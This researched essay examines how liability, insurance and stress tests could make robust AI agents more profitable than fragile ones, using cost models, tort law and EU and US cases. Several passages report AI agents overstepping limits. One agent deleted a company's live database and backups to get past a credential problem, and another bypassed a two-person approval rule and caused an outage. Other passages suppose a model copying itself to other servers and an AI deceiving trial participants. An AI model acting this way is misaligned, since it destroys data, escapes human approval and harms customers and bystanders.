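# Liability, insurance and stress tests as ways to reward robust AI systems

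## Why might competition favour fragile AI systems?

Liability, insurance and stress tests are long-established ways to make companies take account of the harm they might cause. Courts order firms to pay for injuries, insurers charge riskier customers more, and bank supervisors test whether lenders could survive a severe recession. Scholars and insurers now debate whether these tools could make robust artificial intelligence (AI) systems more profitable than fragile ones. Robustness here means how well a system keeps working, and how little harm it does, under unusual, hostile or faulty conditions.

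The debate centres on AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions, such as moving money or editing code, with little human review. Most of them run on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model on which companies build many products. The company that builds an agent is its developer and the company that puts it to use is its deployer, though one firm can be both. When a chatbot makes a mistake, the reader can usually notice it and discard the answer. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should hold back, contrasts this with an agent that has access to tools, where the same mistake can cause an irreversible change.

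### Lean and hedged designs

Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers. In one version, the agent reads each invoice, holds the credentials for the whole bank account and sends the money immediately. In another, the agent can pay only approved suppliers, and only up to a set amount. Each payment waits a day so that staff can cancel it, and a person must approve the first payment to anyone new. The second version is slower, takes up staff time and occasionally holds back a legitimate payment.

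A lean design is tuned for the best average result and has few safeguards or reserves. A hedged design gives up some average performance so that severe failures are fewer or smaller. On an ordinary day, the lean design does better on nearly everything a buyer is likely to check.

An accident in April 2026 shows how much safeguards can matter. PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, had given the coding agent Cursor a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the service used to test changes. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent had a problem with its credentials and deleted a storage volume to get round it. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also deleted the backups. PocketOS had to work from a three-month-old copy until its cloud provider, Railway, recovered the data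 two days later. The agent's written instructions already forbade similar destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but a written instruction does not block an agent from running a command.

Railway had two firmer safeguards, but neither applied. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives Railway's side of the story. The agent had found a digital key on a developer's machine that gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower keys, but its set-up process made the broadest one the easiest to create. Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their services, also held every deletion for 48 hours so that users could undo it. The programming interface that the agent used deleted at once, because automated scripts had long relied on commands that run as soon as a program calls them. Railway was therefore running both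 a hedged and a lean version of the same function. On 1 May Railway (2026) announced the 48-hour delay for the programming interface too.

The model itself was a leading one, which fits a wider pattern. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 incidents from two public databases and concluded that what people can see, stop or undo depends heavily on how a deployer configures the agent. The same model can fail differently on the same task under different configurations. All twelve of their failure types also occurred in agents with low autonomy, so keeping a person involved at each step is not enough by itself to prevent failures. Their counts cover only publicly recorded incidents, so they don't measure how often agents fail in use.

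Rollback, the ability to reverse what an agent has done, is difficult. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, ranks it as the rarest capability in the systems it covers. Even fewer systems can recover a payment that has left the bank than can restore an agent's own records. For a payments agent, a delay before the money moves may therefore be worth more than any repair afterwards.

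Approving an agent's actions takes time and effort, and users look for ways to do less of it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it proceed without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%, so their lighter use of approval may not reflect carelessness. But step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Among customers who build on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

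The same data are evidence against the claim that competition has already stripped safeguards from AI systems. About 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. However, Anthropic's own model assigned those labels, and the data cover one provider's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. Even a rate of 0.8% means 8,000 apparently irreversible actions in every million.

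### Harm to customers and harm to third parties

Buyers do pay for reliability when they can observe it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that market forces would often push firms to make products safer even without liability, because sales may fall when products hurt buyers. Something similar is visible with AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because of worries about errors and malfunctions. Railway changed its interface within days of a customer's very public complaint.

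Even where the victim is the customer, this discipline works only if the buyer can judge the risk. A buyer who tries a payments agent for a month will learn how quickly it clears invoices, but will almost never see a failure that happens once in a hundred years of operation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that average benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to how reliably a system operates in the world. In the economic models reviewed in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), the less consumers can see of a product's safety, the further a firm's care tends to fall below the level that would be best for society.

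Third parties harmed by an AI system can't respond by taking their business elsewhere, because they bought nothing from the firm. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, distinguishes accidents that harm customers from accidents that harm third parties. The first kind includes harm to a user who follows bad advice from a model. The second would include crimes committed by a model that copied itself to other servers during testing. A buyer who pays extra for a hedged agent also gets only part of the benefit, because much of the protection goes to third parties.

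Such cases already exist on a smaller scale. While fixing a bug, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. Wang and colleagues note that the people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent. Harm of this sort is often spread thinly over many people, slow to appear, or difficult to trace to its source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists all of these as conditions under which private firms have less reason to invest in safety.

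The two groups can overlap. The car rental firms that spent a day rebuilding their bookings from payment records and emails were customers of PocketOS, but they had not chosen the coding agent. They could punish PocketOS by leaving, but they could put pressure on the agent's developer only through PocketOS. Such pressure can weaken with each additional company between the affected customer and the developer.

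### A running example

In a made-up example, a payments service could use one of two designs. Either could cause $500m of harm to outsiders, for example by flooding the banking system with false orders that freeze other companies' accounts. The lean design earns $10m a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing that harm, while the hedged design earns $8m a year and has a 0.1% annual chance.

Expected harm, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is $5m a year for the lean design (1% of $500m) and $0.5m for the hedged one.

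| Per year | Lean design | Hedged design |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before any payment for harm | $10m | $8m |
| Chance of a $500m harm to outsiders | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected harm | $5m | $0.5m |
| Profit minus expected harm | $5m | $7.5m |
| Profit of a firm that pays nothing for harm | $10m | $8m |

When outsiders' losses are counted, the hedged design is worth $7.5m to society and the lean one $5m. But a firm that pays nothing for the harm builds the lean design, which is worth $10m to it rather than $8m, because the hedge would cost the firm $2m a year and the $4.5m it saves would go to other people.

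Experience would be slow to correct the choice. A lean service has about a 90% chance of running for ten years without the accident, and over that time it earns $20m more than its rival. An investor who compared the two firms after ten years would most likely find that neither had suffered the accident and that the lean one had earned more.

### What competition adds

Competition removes the slack that lets an owner choose the hedged design, though it isn't the root of the problem. A monopolist that cared only about profit and paid nothing for harm would also choose the lean design. A monopolist who worried about harm to strangers could build the hedged service and accept earning $8m. With a lean competitor in the market, the same owner would face a firm that could give up $2m a year by cutting prices and still earn as much as the hedged service.

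Some evidence from other industries is consistent with this argument. Trout discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm can fail because its profits are too low or because an accident ruins it. When low profits are the main danger, the firm spends too little on care, since every dollar spent on precaution brings it closer to insolvency. Empirical studies have found that firms under financial strain have less safe products or more workplace injuries, though tight budgets could lead to these outcomes in several ways. One study also linked industry concentration to greater investment in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

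Competition may instead push firms to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice, cost the firms money through lost reputation or regulatory penalties. Spending on safety lowers those costs, and a firm with lower costs takes sales from its rivals. Each firm therefore tends to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The provider, however, may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the value of a safer model.

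Tsoy's model conflicts with the running example less than it appears to, because the two make different assumptions about harm and who pays for it. The model covers frequent, lower-impact errors but not catastrophes, and its competing firms already bear the cost of their accidents. In the running example, the harm is rare and falls on outsiders, and the firm pays nothing. Competition favours the firm with lower private costs, so it can reward safety in the first case and penalise it in the second. It therefore matters who can make the firm bear a cost for the harm, and when.

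### Three levers

Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court orders the firm to compensate the people it injured. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the two basic rules. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the court's standard required. Product liability applies to makers and sellers when a defective product causes harm. A court must determine who caused the loss and how large it was, and in negligence cases it must also decide what reasonable care would have been. Liability may have much less effect on a firm with too few assets to pay.

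An insurer covers specified losses in return for a premium. If the premium reflects risk, the firm pays for a possible accident in regular instalments before any accident occurs, and it can lower the premium by taking precautions that the insurer can see. The insurer needs to estimate how likely a loss is, how large it might be and how much each safeguard reduces the risk. Insurance also creates moral hazard, which means that the firm takes less care because someone else bears the loss. A firm that would not have to compensate outsiders for harming them has little reason to insure against that harm.

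A stress test estimates, before any harm occurs, how an institution or system would fare in a specified severe scenario. Bank supervisors link the results to capital, the owners' money in a firm, which absorbs losses before creditors do. A capital buffer is extra capital that a firm must hold above its minimum to absorb losses. The tester has to choose the right scenarios and predict how the firm or system would behave in them, which is hard when the worst failures are ones that nobody has yet seen.

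A penalty for failure can leave unchanged which design survives in the market. A court might make the lean firm pay $500m after an accident, but in most decades there would be no such judgment. The threat alters the design only if the owners take it seriously in the years when nothing goes wrong, and the hedged rival may have closed before any judgment is made. An accurate insurance premium for full liability would reduce profits every year. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, it would take $5m from the lean firm and $0.5m from the hedged one, leaving them with $5m and $7.5m. A buffer could have a similar effect if owners had to tie up more money for a design that did worse in the test. In both cases the charge has to differ between the designs. A flat fee of $3m on each would leave the lean firm with $7m and the hedged firm with $5m, so the lean design would still be more profitable.

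## When does liability make the safer design pay?

Economists usually begin with an accident that only one side can prevent. A firm spends x on care, and an accident that causes harm H happens with probability p(x). The probability falls as the firm spends more, though each extra dollar buys a smaller reduction. The total cost to society is x + p(x)H, the spending on care plus the expected harm. The best level of care, x*, minimizes this total. Below x*, another dollar of care prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and above x* it prevents less.

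A firm that never pays for harm bears only the cost x, so it keeps x as low as it can. Strict liability makes the firm pay H whenever an accident happens, so it faces the same total cost as society and chooses x* out of self-interest. In the running example, this makes the hedged design more profitable, at $7.5m a year against $5m.

### Care under negligence

A negligence rule can lead to the same choice. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Under the Hand formula, an owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. If the precaution only lowers the probability of an accident, the court should compare B with the reduction in expected loss. The hedge costs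 $2m a year and lowers expected harm by $4.5m, so a court that applied the formula correctly would hold the lean firm negligent.

If the court's standard is x*, a firm that meets it has no reason to spend more, because extra care gives it no further protection from lawsuits. If the firm spends less, it bears the full cost x + p(x)H. That is at least x* + p(x*)H, which is more than the x* it would spend by complying. Shavell credits the economist John Brown with the first proof, in 1973, that both rules produce the best level of care. In the running example, negligence leaves the hedged firm with $8m and the lean firm with $5m.

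Under a negligence rule, courts can't hold a firm to precautions they can't observe. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the mirror. For a payments agent, one such precaution might be whether the employee who approves new suppliers reads the invoices or just clicks through them. Strict liability still rewards careful reading, because the firm pays less in damages when there are fewer accidents.

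### How much of a risky activity

Even a careful firm causes some accidents, and it causes more as it does more business. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that a negligence rule gives careful firms no reason to consider these accidents when they decide how much business to do. Taxi drivers who take due care pay nothing when they hit a pedestrian, so their fares leave out the cost of those accidents and passengers take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the expected harm and demand falls.

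The same thing could happen with the hedged payments service. Suppose its owner could open a second one in a small market, where it would earn $0.3m and add $0.5m of expected harm a year. Under negligence the owner would open it, since the hedged design counts as reasonable care. Under strict liability the second service would lose $0.2m a year, so the owner would not open it.

Legal scholars disagree about how much this matters for AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil observes that courts in negligence cases consider whether a driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to others. He expects them likewise to consider whether an AI developer ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have released a poorly understood model at all.

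Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be a failure of care. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no AI developer that had answered a lawsuit over dangerous model behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The companies argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. The drug case is extreme, though, because it concerns a product nobody should use. A court may still find it hard to decide that a developer sold a useful model to too many customers.

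Victims can sometimes prevent harm too. A company might keep a second bank account in case a faulty agent freezes the first, but it has less reason to do so if it expects full compensation. Courts can restore that incentive by denying compensation to careless victims. However, Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm gets both sides' level of activity right, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is therefore more attractive when restraining the injurer matters most, such as when strangers can do little to protect themselves.

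### Firms that can't pay

All these results assume that the firm pays what it owes. A firm with $50m of assets can lose only $50m, whatever the court awards. Under strict liability, its expected payment is $0.5m a year with the lean design and $0.05m with the hedged one. It therefore chooses the lean design, which earns it $9.5m, over the hedged one, which earns it $7.95m. Such a firm is called judgment-proof because it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, which weakens its incentive to prevent that harm.

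| Annual profit after expected payments | Lean design | Hedged design |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $10m | $8m |
| Strict liability, firm can pay in full | $5m | $7.5m |
| Negligence, firm can pay in full | $5m | $8m |
| Strict liability, firm has $50m of assets | $9.5m | $7.95m |

The hedge lowers the annual chance of an accident by 0.9 percentage points and costs $2m. Owners gain from it only if they have at least $222m to lose ($2m divided by 0.009), including the value of the business itself. To an investor who wants a 10% annual return, a service that earns $10m a year indefinitely is worth $100m, so a firm that owned little else would still choose the lean design.

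Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they put into a company, also makes gambles attractive. Suppose the $50m firm could earn an extra $1m a year through a change that doubled the possible harm to $1bn. Its owners would gain, because an accident would still cost them only $50m. Owners can keep the firm's assets low by paying out profits as dividends. A rich parent company can limit its losses by putting the service in a subsidiary with little money of its own, since courts usually treat the two as separate companies.

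The largest AI developers have far more than $222m, but they may also be able to cause far more harm. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares possible AI catastrophes with Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125bn of damage, and with the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16tn. If the harm and profits in the running example were both a thousand times larger, the harm would be $500bn, and the firm would choose the hedged design only if it had at least $222bn at stake.

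Negligence does slightly better than strict liability when a firm has few assets. Under negligence, the hedged firm would owe nothing after an accident, so it becomes the better business at $200m of assets rather than $222m. Ramakrishnan illustrates the general argument with a developer that has $5bn and could cause $200bn of harm. The developer can spend $10m to cut the risk from 2% to 1%, $50m to cut it to 0.5%, or $200m to cut it to 0.1%. The $200m programme is best for society. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the $10m programme because its expected cost is $60m, including the 1% chance of losing $5bn, compared with $75m for the $50m programme.

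If courts accepted the $50m programme as reasonable care, a negligence rule would make it the cheapest choice, because the developer would owe nothing after an accident. Ramakrishnan says negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the $200m programme. But on his figures, the developer could spend $10m and accept liability, for a total expected cost of $60m, so it would not spend $200m under any standard of care.

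### Harm that never reaches a court

A firm with ample assets has a similar incentive if it expects courts to make it pay for only part of the harm. In the running example, the hedged design pays only if the firm expects to bear at least 44% of the harm ($2m divided by $4.5m). The $222m threshold is 44% of $500m. The two problems can also combine, as when a firm with $300m expects to escape 40% of judgments. It then has only $180m at stake on average, which is below the threshold, so it stays with the lean design.

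Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, counted the inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit among the main factors in choosing between liability and regulation. AI developers can escape liability in many ways. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. Several companies may have contributed to the product. Judges also sometimes limit a firm's liability for enormous losses because they consider full liability unfair or socially undesirable.

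Because claimants must prove who caused the harm, liability can even favour a riskier release. When customers use a model through a developer's own service, the developer's logs may contain evidence that an attacker used it. The developer has no such record when people download a model and run it themselves. Ramakrishnan argues that this gives a developer a reason to prefer the downloadable version, even if it is easier to misuse. Under a negligence rule, however, a court may find the release careless, which gives the developer a reason to avoid it.

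Developers may also avoid testing for dangers, because the results could later help a victim prove that the company knew about those dangers. Good records can help the company too, by showing that it took reasonable care. But Ramakrishnan thinks the risk of suppressed evidence is serious enough to need regulation that makes companies investigate their models before an accident. Strict liability wouldn't remove the problem, since the records could still help a victim show what caused the harm.

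### Charging for catastrophes in advance

When some harms never reach a court, higher damages in the cases that do can restore a firm's incentive to take care. If half of all victims successfully sue, for example, their damages would need to double. Damages beyond the victim's own loss are called punitive damages. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using them to address disasters too large for any company to pay for afterwards. He would make developers of advanced AI strictly liable, and add punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

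In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. The 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10m. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn. The expected cost of that risk is $2bn. Divided among the 100 participants, it would give each of them another $20m in punitive damages.

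The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive award is

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

where N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, CP is the plaintiff's own loss and CT is the total expected loss that courts can compensate. EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries that courts can compensate. If halving the small harm also halves the large risk, EP is 1. If it cuts the large risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

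In the running example, the scheme could change the choice of a firm with only $50m. Suppose the lean design also caused a $1m accident every two years on average, and the hedged design caused one every twenty years. A punitive award of $10m per accident would cost the lean firm $5m a year and the hedged firm $0.5m, which equals each design's expected annual harm from the $500m disaster. After also paying ordinary compensation for the small accidents, the lean firm would earn $4.5m a year and the hedged firm $7.45m.

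The calculation depends on small accidents being common. If the lean design caused one only every fifty years, the award would have to be $250m, and the firm could pay only $50m of it. That averages $1m a year, too little to justify a $2m hedge. Weil makes the same point on a larger scale. If there were 1,000 smaller accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the biggest insurable loss, but only ten times larger if there were ten. He told Filan in the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that the largest insurance policies are about $10bn, which would make the two limits $10tn and $100bn.

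The precautions that prevent small accidents must also reduce the risk of the large one. Suppose the lean firm could buy a filter for $0.5m a year that caught every small batch of false orders but did nothing to stop the $500m disaster. It would buy the filter, avoid every punitive award and keep the lean design. Weil's formula gives less weight to injuries whose prevention does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and reducing the number of small accidents wouldn't lower the total punitive bill. But he acknowledges that a firm could avoid the bill by eliminating them altogether, because no plaintiff would be left to sue. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either this problem or a shortage of smaller accidents, though either could defeat the scheme.

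Courts would also have to estimate the probability of something that didn't happen. If the jury in the clinical trial case put the risk at 0.02% rather than 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2bn to $200m. Weil suggests that juries could use tests of what the model can do and how likely it is to do it, and should judge the risk by what the developer knew or should have known when it deployed the system. He told Filan that individual awards can be inaccurate as long as juries don't consistently err in one direction. That works if developers expect the average award to be right, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to check the average against.

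Existing American law is also an obstacle. Courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the compensation. In Weil's clinical trial example, the ratio is 200 to one. He thinks legislation is the better way to make the change, partly because developers could then know the rules before the first accident. A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would impose strict liability only after a disaster, such as 100 deaths or $1bn of property damage, so it would not increase what a developer owes for a near miss.

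Friedman would instead make other leading AI companies pay whatever the responsible company can't. Each company's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power it used and its revenue from AI. The companies would then have a reason to monitor one another and share safety methods. A firm might take less care if it knew its rivals would cover its losses, so Friedman suggests that rivals should normally pay only after the firm has exhausted its own money. The scheme would do little to change the $50m payments firm's own incentives, because its owners would still lose $50m after an accident. Only pressure from its rivals could move them to the hedged design.

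### Regulation, lost benefits and the cost of insurance

Van der Merwe and colleagues see liability as a stopgap until governments regulate advanced AI, and as a supplement to regulation afterwards. Court cases can take years or decades, and most end in settlements that create no new law. Liability's effect on a company also depends on the company's own estimate of the danger, so the companies that most underestimate the risk may be the most eager to release models. A regulator can require the same precautions of everyone.

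Weil answers that a regulator must also estimate the risk, and must do so before the system has failed, whereas a jury would at least know how it went wrong. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, so a list of required precautions might not be enough. Strict liability rewards a company for finding a better method, while under negligence a court mainly asks whether the company used the established ones. Because some companies will underestimate the danger, he would require insurance, so that an insurer's judgment also counts. His argument is strongest for risks that cause smaller accidents before a major one. When there are no earlier accidents for a jury to learn from, regulation has the advantage.

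Strict liability can also discourage products that do more good than harm. Suppose a developer could earn $3m from a model that finds software flaws. Attackers would use it to cause $5m of harm, but other people would use it to prevent $20m of harm. Under strict liability the developer would lose $2m by releasing it, although society would gain. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because a court can consider such benefits. Weil would keep strict liability and pay developers directly for the benefits, through grants, tax credits or prizes. That works only if governments can identify the valuable models and fund them well enough.

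Another objection to strict liability is the cost of compensation. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld points out that many accident victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. Under strict liability, the company's insurer covers the same injuries, and customers pay for that cover through higher prices. People could end up worse off if the extra safety is worth less than the extra insurance costs. This objection is strongest for ordinary injuries that health insurers already cover, and weaker for a catastrophe or for a frozen bank account that the victim's own policy doesn't cover.

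### Liability and innovation

Evidence from other industries suggests that liability can encourage or discourage new designs. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturing businesses in the early 1980s, using insurance data to measure their liability costs. At average liability costs, liability raised the ratio of research and development spending to sales by about 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. At very high liability costs, the effect turned negative. The study compared industries that differed in many other ways, and more research doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents.

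Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that liability risk greatly reduced innovation in medical implants. Around 1990, some manufacturers of jaw and breast implants faced lawsuits they couldn't afford, and patients sued the much richer companies that had supplied the materials, such as DuPont. Several suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Afterward, implant patents fell by about 36% relative to patents for other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting of the materials showed no significant change. In 1998 Congress passed a law that protected suppliers from many such lawsuits.

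The study counts patents, not injuries, so it can't show whether patients were safer without the missing implants. It does show that when a company has too few assets, its wealthier supplier can be held liable. The developer of a foundation model could face the same pressure if a small payments firm caused $500m of harm and couldn't pay. The developer might respond by making its model safer. But if payments firms brought in little revenue compared with what lawsuits could cost, it might stop selling to all of them, including those with hedged designs.

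## What does the law make AI companies pay for now?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law that makes AI companies pay for all the harm their systems cause. Victims mostly rely on older rules about defective products, negligence and contracts, which judges and legislators are extending to software. How much these rules reward a hedged design depends on what victims must prove and which losses they can recover.

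### Europe's new product rules

The biggest change comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive. It covers products that companies place on the EU market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still applies to older products. Victims will sue under national law, because a directive only sets out what each member state's law must achieve.

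Software now expressly counts as a product, whether it runs on the user's own machine or in the cloud. Lawyers used to disagree about whether it did, as Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business, but free software can still count as a product if a company supplies it commercially.

Victims can sue the manufacturer, which includes a company that sells another firm's system under its own name. They can also sue the maker of a defective component. A foundation model inside a payments agent could be such a component, and if the model's developer and the agent's manufacturer were both liable, either might have to pay the full amount. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable too. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes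 a manufacturer. Januschewsky doubts that a firm becomes one merely by using someone else's AI tool internally.

Victims have to prove that a product was defective, but not that its manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, cybersecurity requirements and the effects of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. They can't find a product defective only because a better one exists, so a hedged rival on the market wouldn't by itself make the lean design defective. If a court does find a defect, the manufacturer pays however careful it was. A design that fails less often therefore saves the manufacturer money, much as it would under strict liability.

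Liability also gives manufacturers a reason to make their products secure, because they can't reduce what they owe a victim by blaming an attacker who exploited a defect.

Only individuals are entitled to compensation, and only for death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The defective product itself, property used exclusively for work, and data used for work are excluded. Lost income counts only if it results from a covered loss, such as an injury. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), this makes companies that sell AI agents liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

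This excludes the entire $500m in the running example, since the victims are companies that can't use their bank accounts. It would also exclude the database that PocketOS lost. If injuries to individuals instead made up 30% of the harm, the firm would owe $150m after an accident. The hedge would then save it $1.35m a year in expected damages, still less than the $2m it costs. The directive gives a much stronger incentive to makers of medical or driving systems, whose failures injure people.

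### Proving a defect

Because AI systems are hard for outsiders to investigate, the European Union has tried to make defects and causation easier to prove. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the defect typically causes that kind of harm, the court also presumes that it did so in this case.

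Another presumption, which could matter more for AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, and good logs and test results make that easier. But a company can disclose only the evidence it has, so the disclosure rule doesn't fully remove the incentive to avoid testing.

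Manufacturers still have several defences, and can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That doesn't work if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. AI developers often keep that control for years, so they can be liable for failing to fix a defective model as well as for releasing it.

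A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer can't use this defence just because it didn't know about the defect, if other researchers already knew how to find it. But the defence weakens the reward for general precautions, such as payment limits and delays, which are most useful against failures that nobody has foreseen. Member states may remove the defence for particular products, and some may keep older laws that exclude it.

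### Late national laws

Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law on 8 October 2026, and the government published it on 27 October. Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) reported in September that Lithuania had adopted its law in June and Croatia in July, and that twelve other countries had drafts. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a survey from around mid-year, found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

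Delay matters because a victim generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim may be able to claim compensation from a state that missed the deadline. But existing AI products may not stay under the old rules for long. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring an older product under the new rules.

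### The directive that Europe withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let businesses as well as individuals claim for any type of loss that national law already compensated. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a victim had proved certain kinds of fault, courts could have presumed that the fault led to the AI system's harmful output. The proposal would have made negligence claims easier without introducing strict liability.

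The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. In October 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

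The frozen companies in the running example would therefore rely mainly on national fault rules for compensation, and these differ by country. French law has a broad principle that anyone whose fault causes a loss must compensate for it, even if the loss is purely financial. German law usually protects listed interests such as health and property, so a company that has lost only money has a harder case.

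### When American courts treat software as a product

State law governs most American claims over defective products. A central question for AI has been whether a chatbot is a product or something closer to a service or a piece of writing. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, a service where users talk to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide.

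In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. At that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, reports that the case was settled and dismissed in October 2026. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no jury decided whether the design was defective.

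The distinction between design and content matters for safeguards because a claimant can point to a missing age check, or a missing limit on certain conversations, and argue that a safer version of the same product was available. In many states, claimants who allege a defective design must identify a reasonable alternative, so a competitor's hedged system could be more useful evidence in the United States than in Europe. But if a court accepts the hedged design as reasonable, its maker may owe nothing when it fails. American design law here works much like negligence, even where courts call it strict liability.

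Families have made similar arguments against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in California in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT's design encouraged dependence and that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides.

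The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, alleged in a suit filed in December 2025 that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Adams was not part of the conversation, so claims like this one come closer to the central problem of harm to strangers.

### The Tesla verdict

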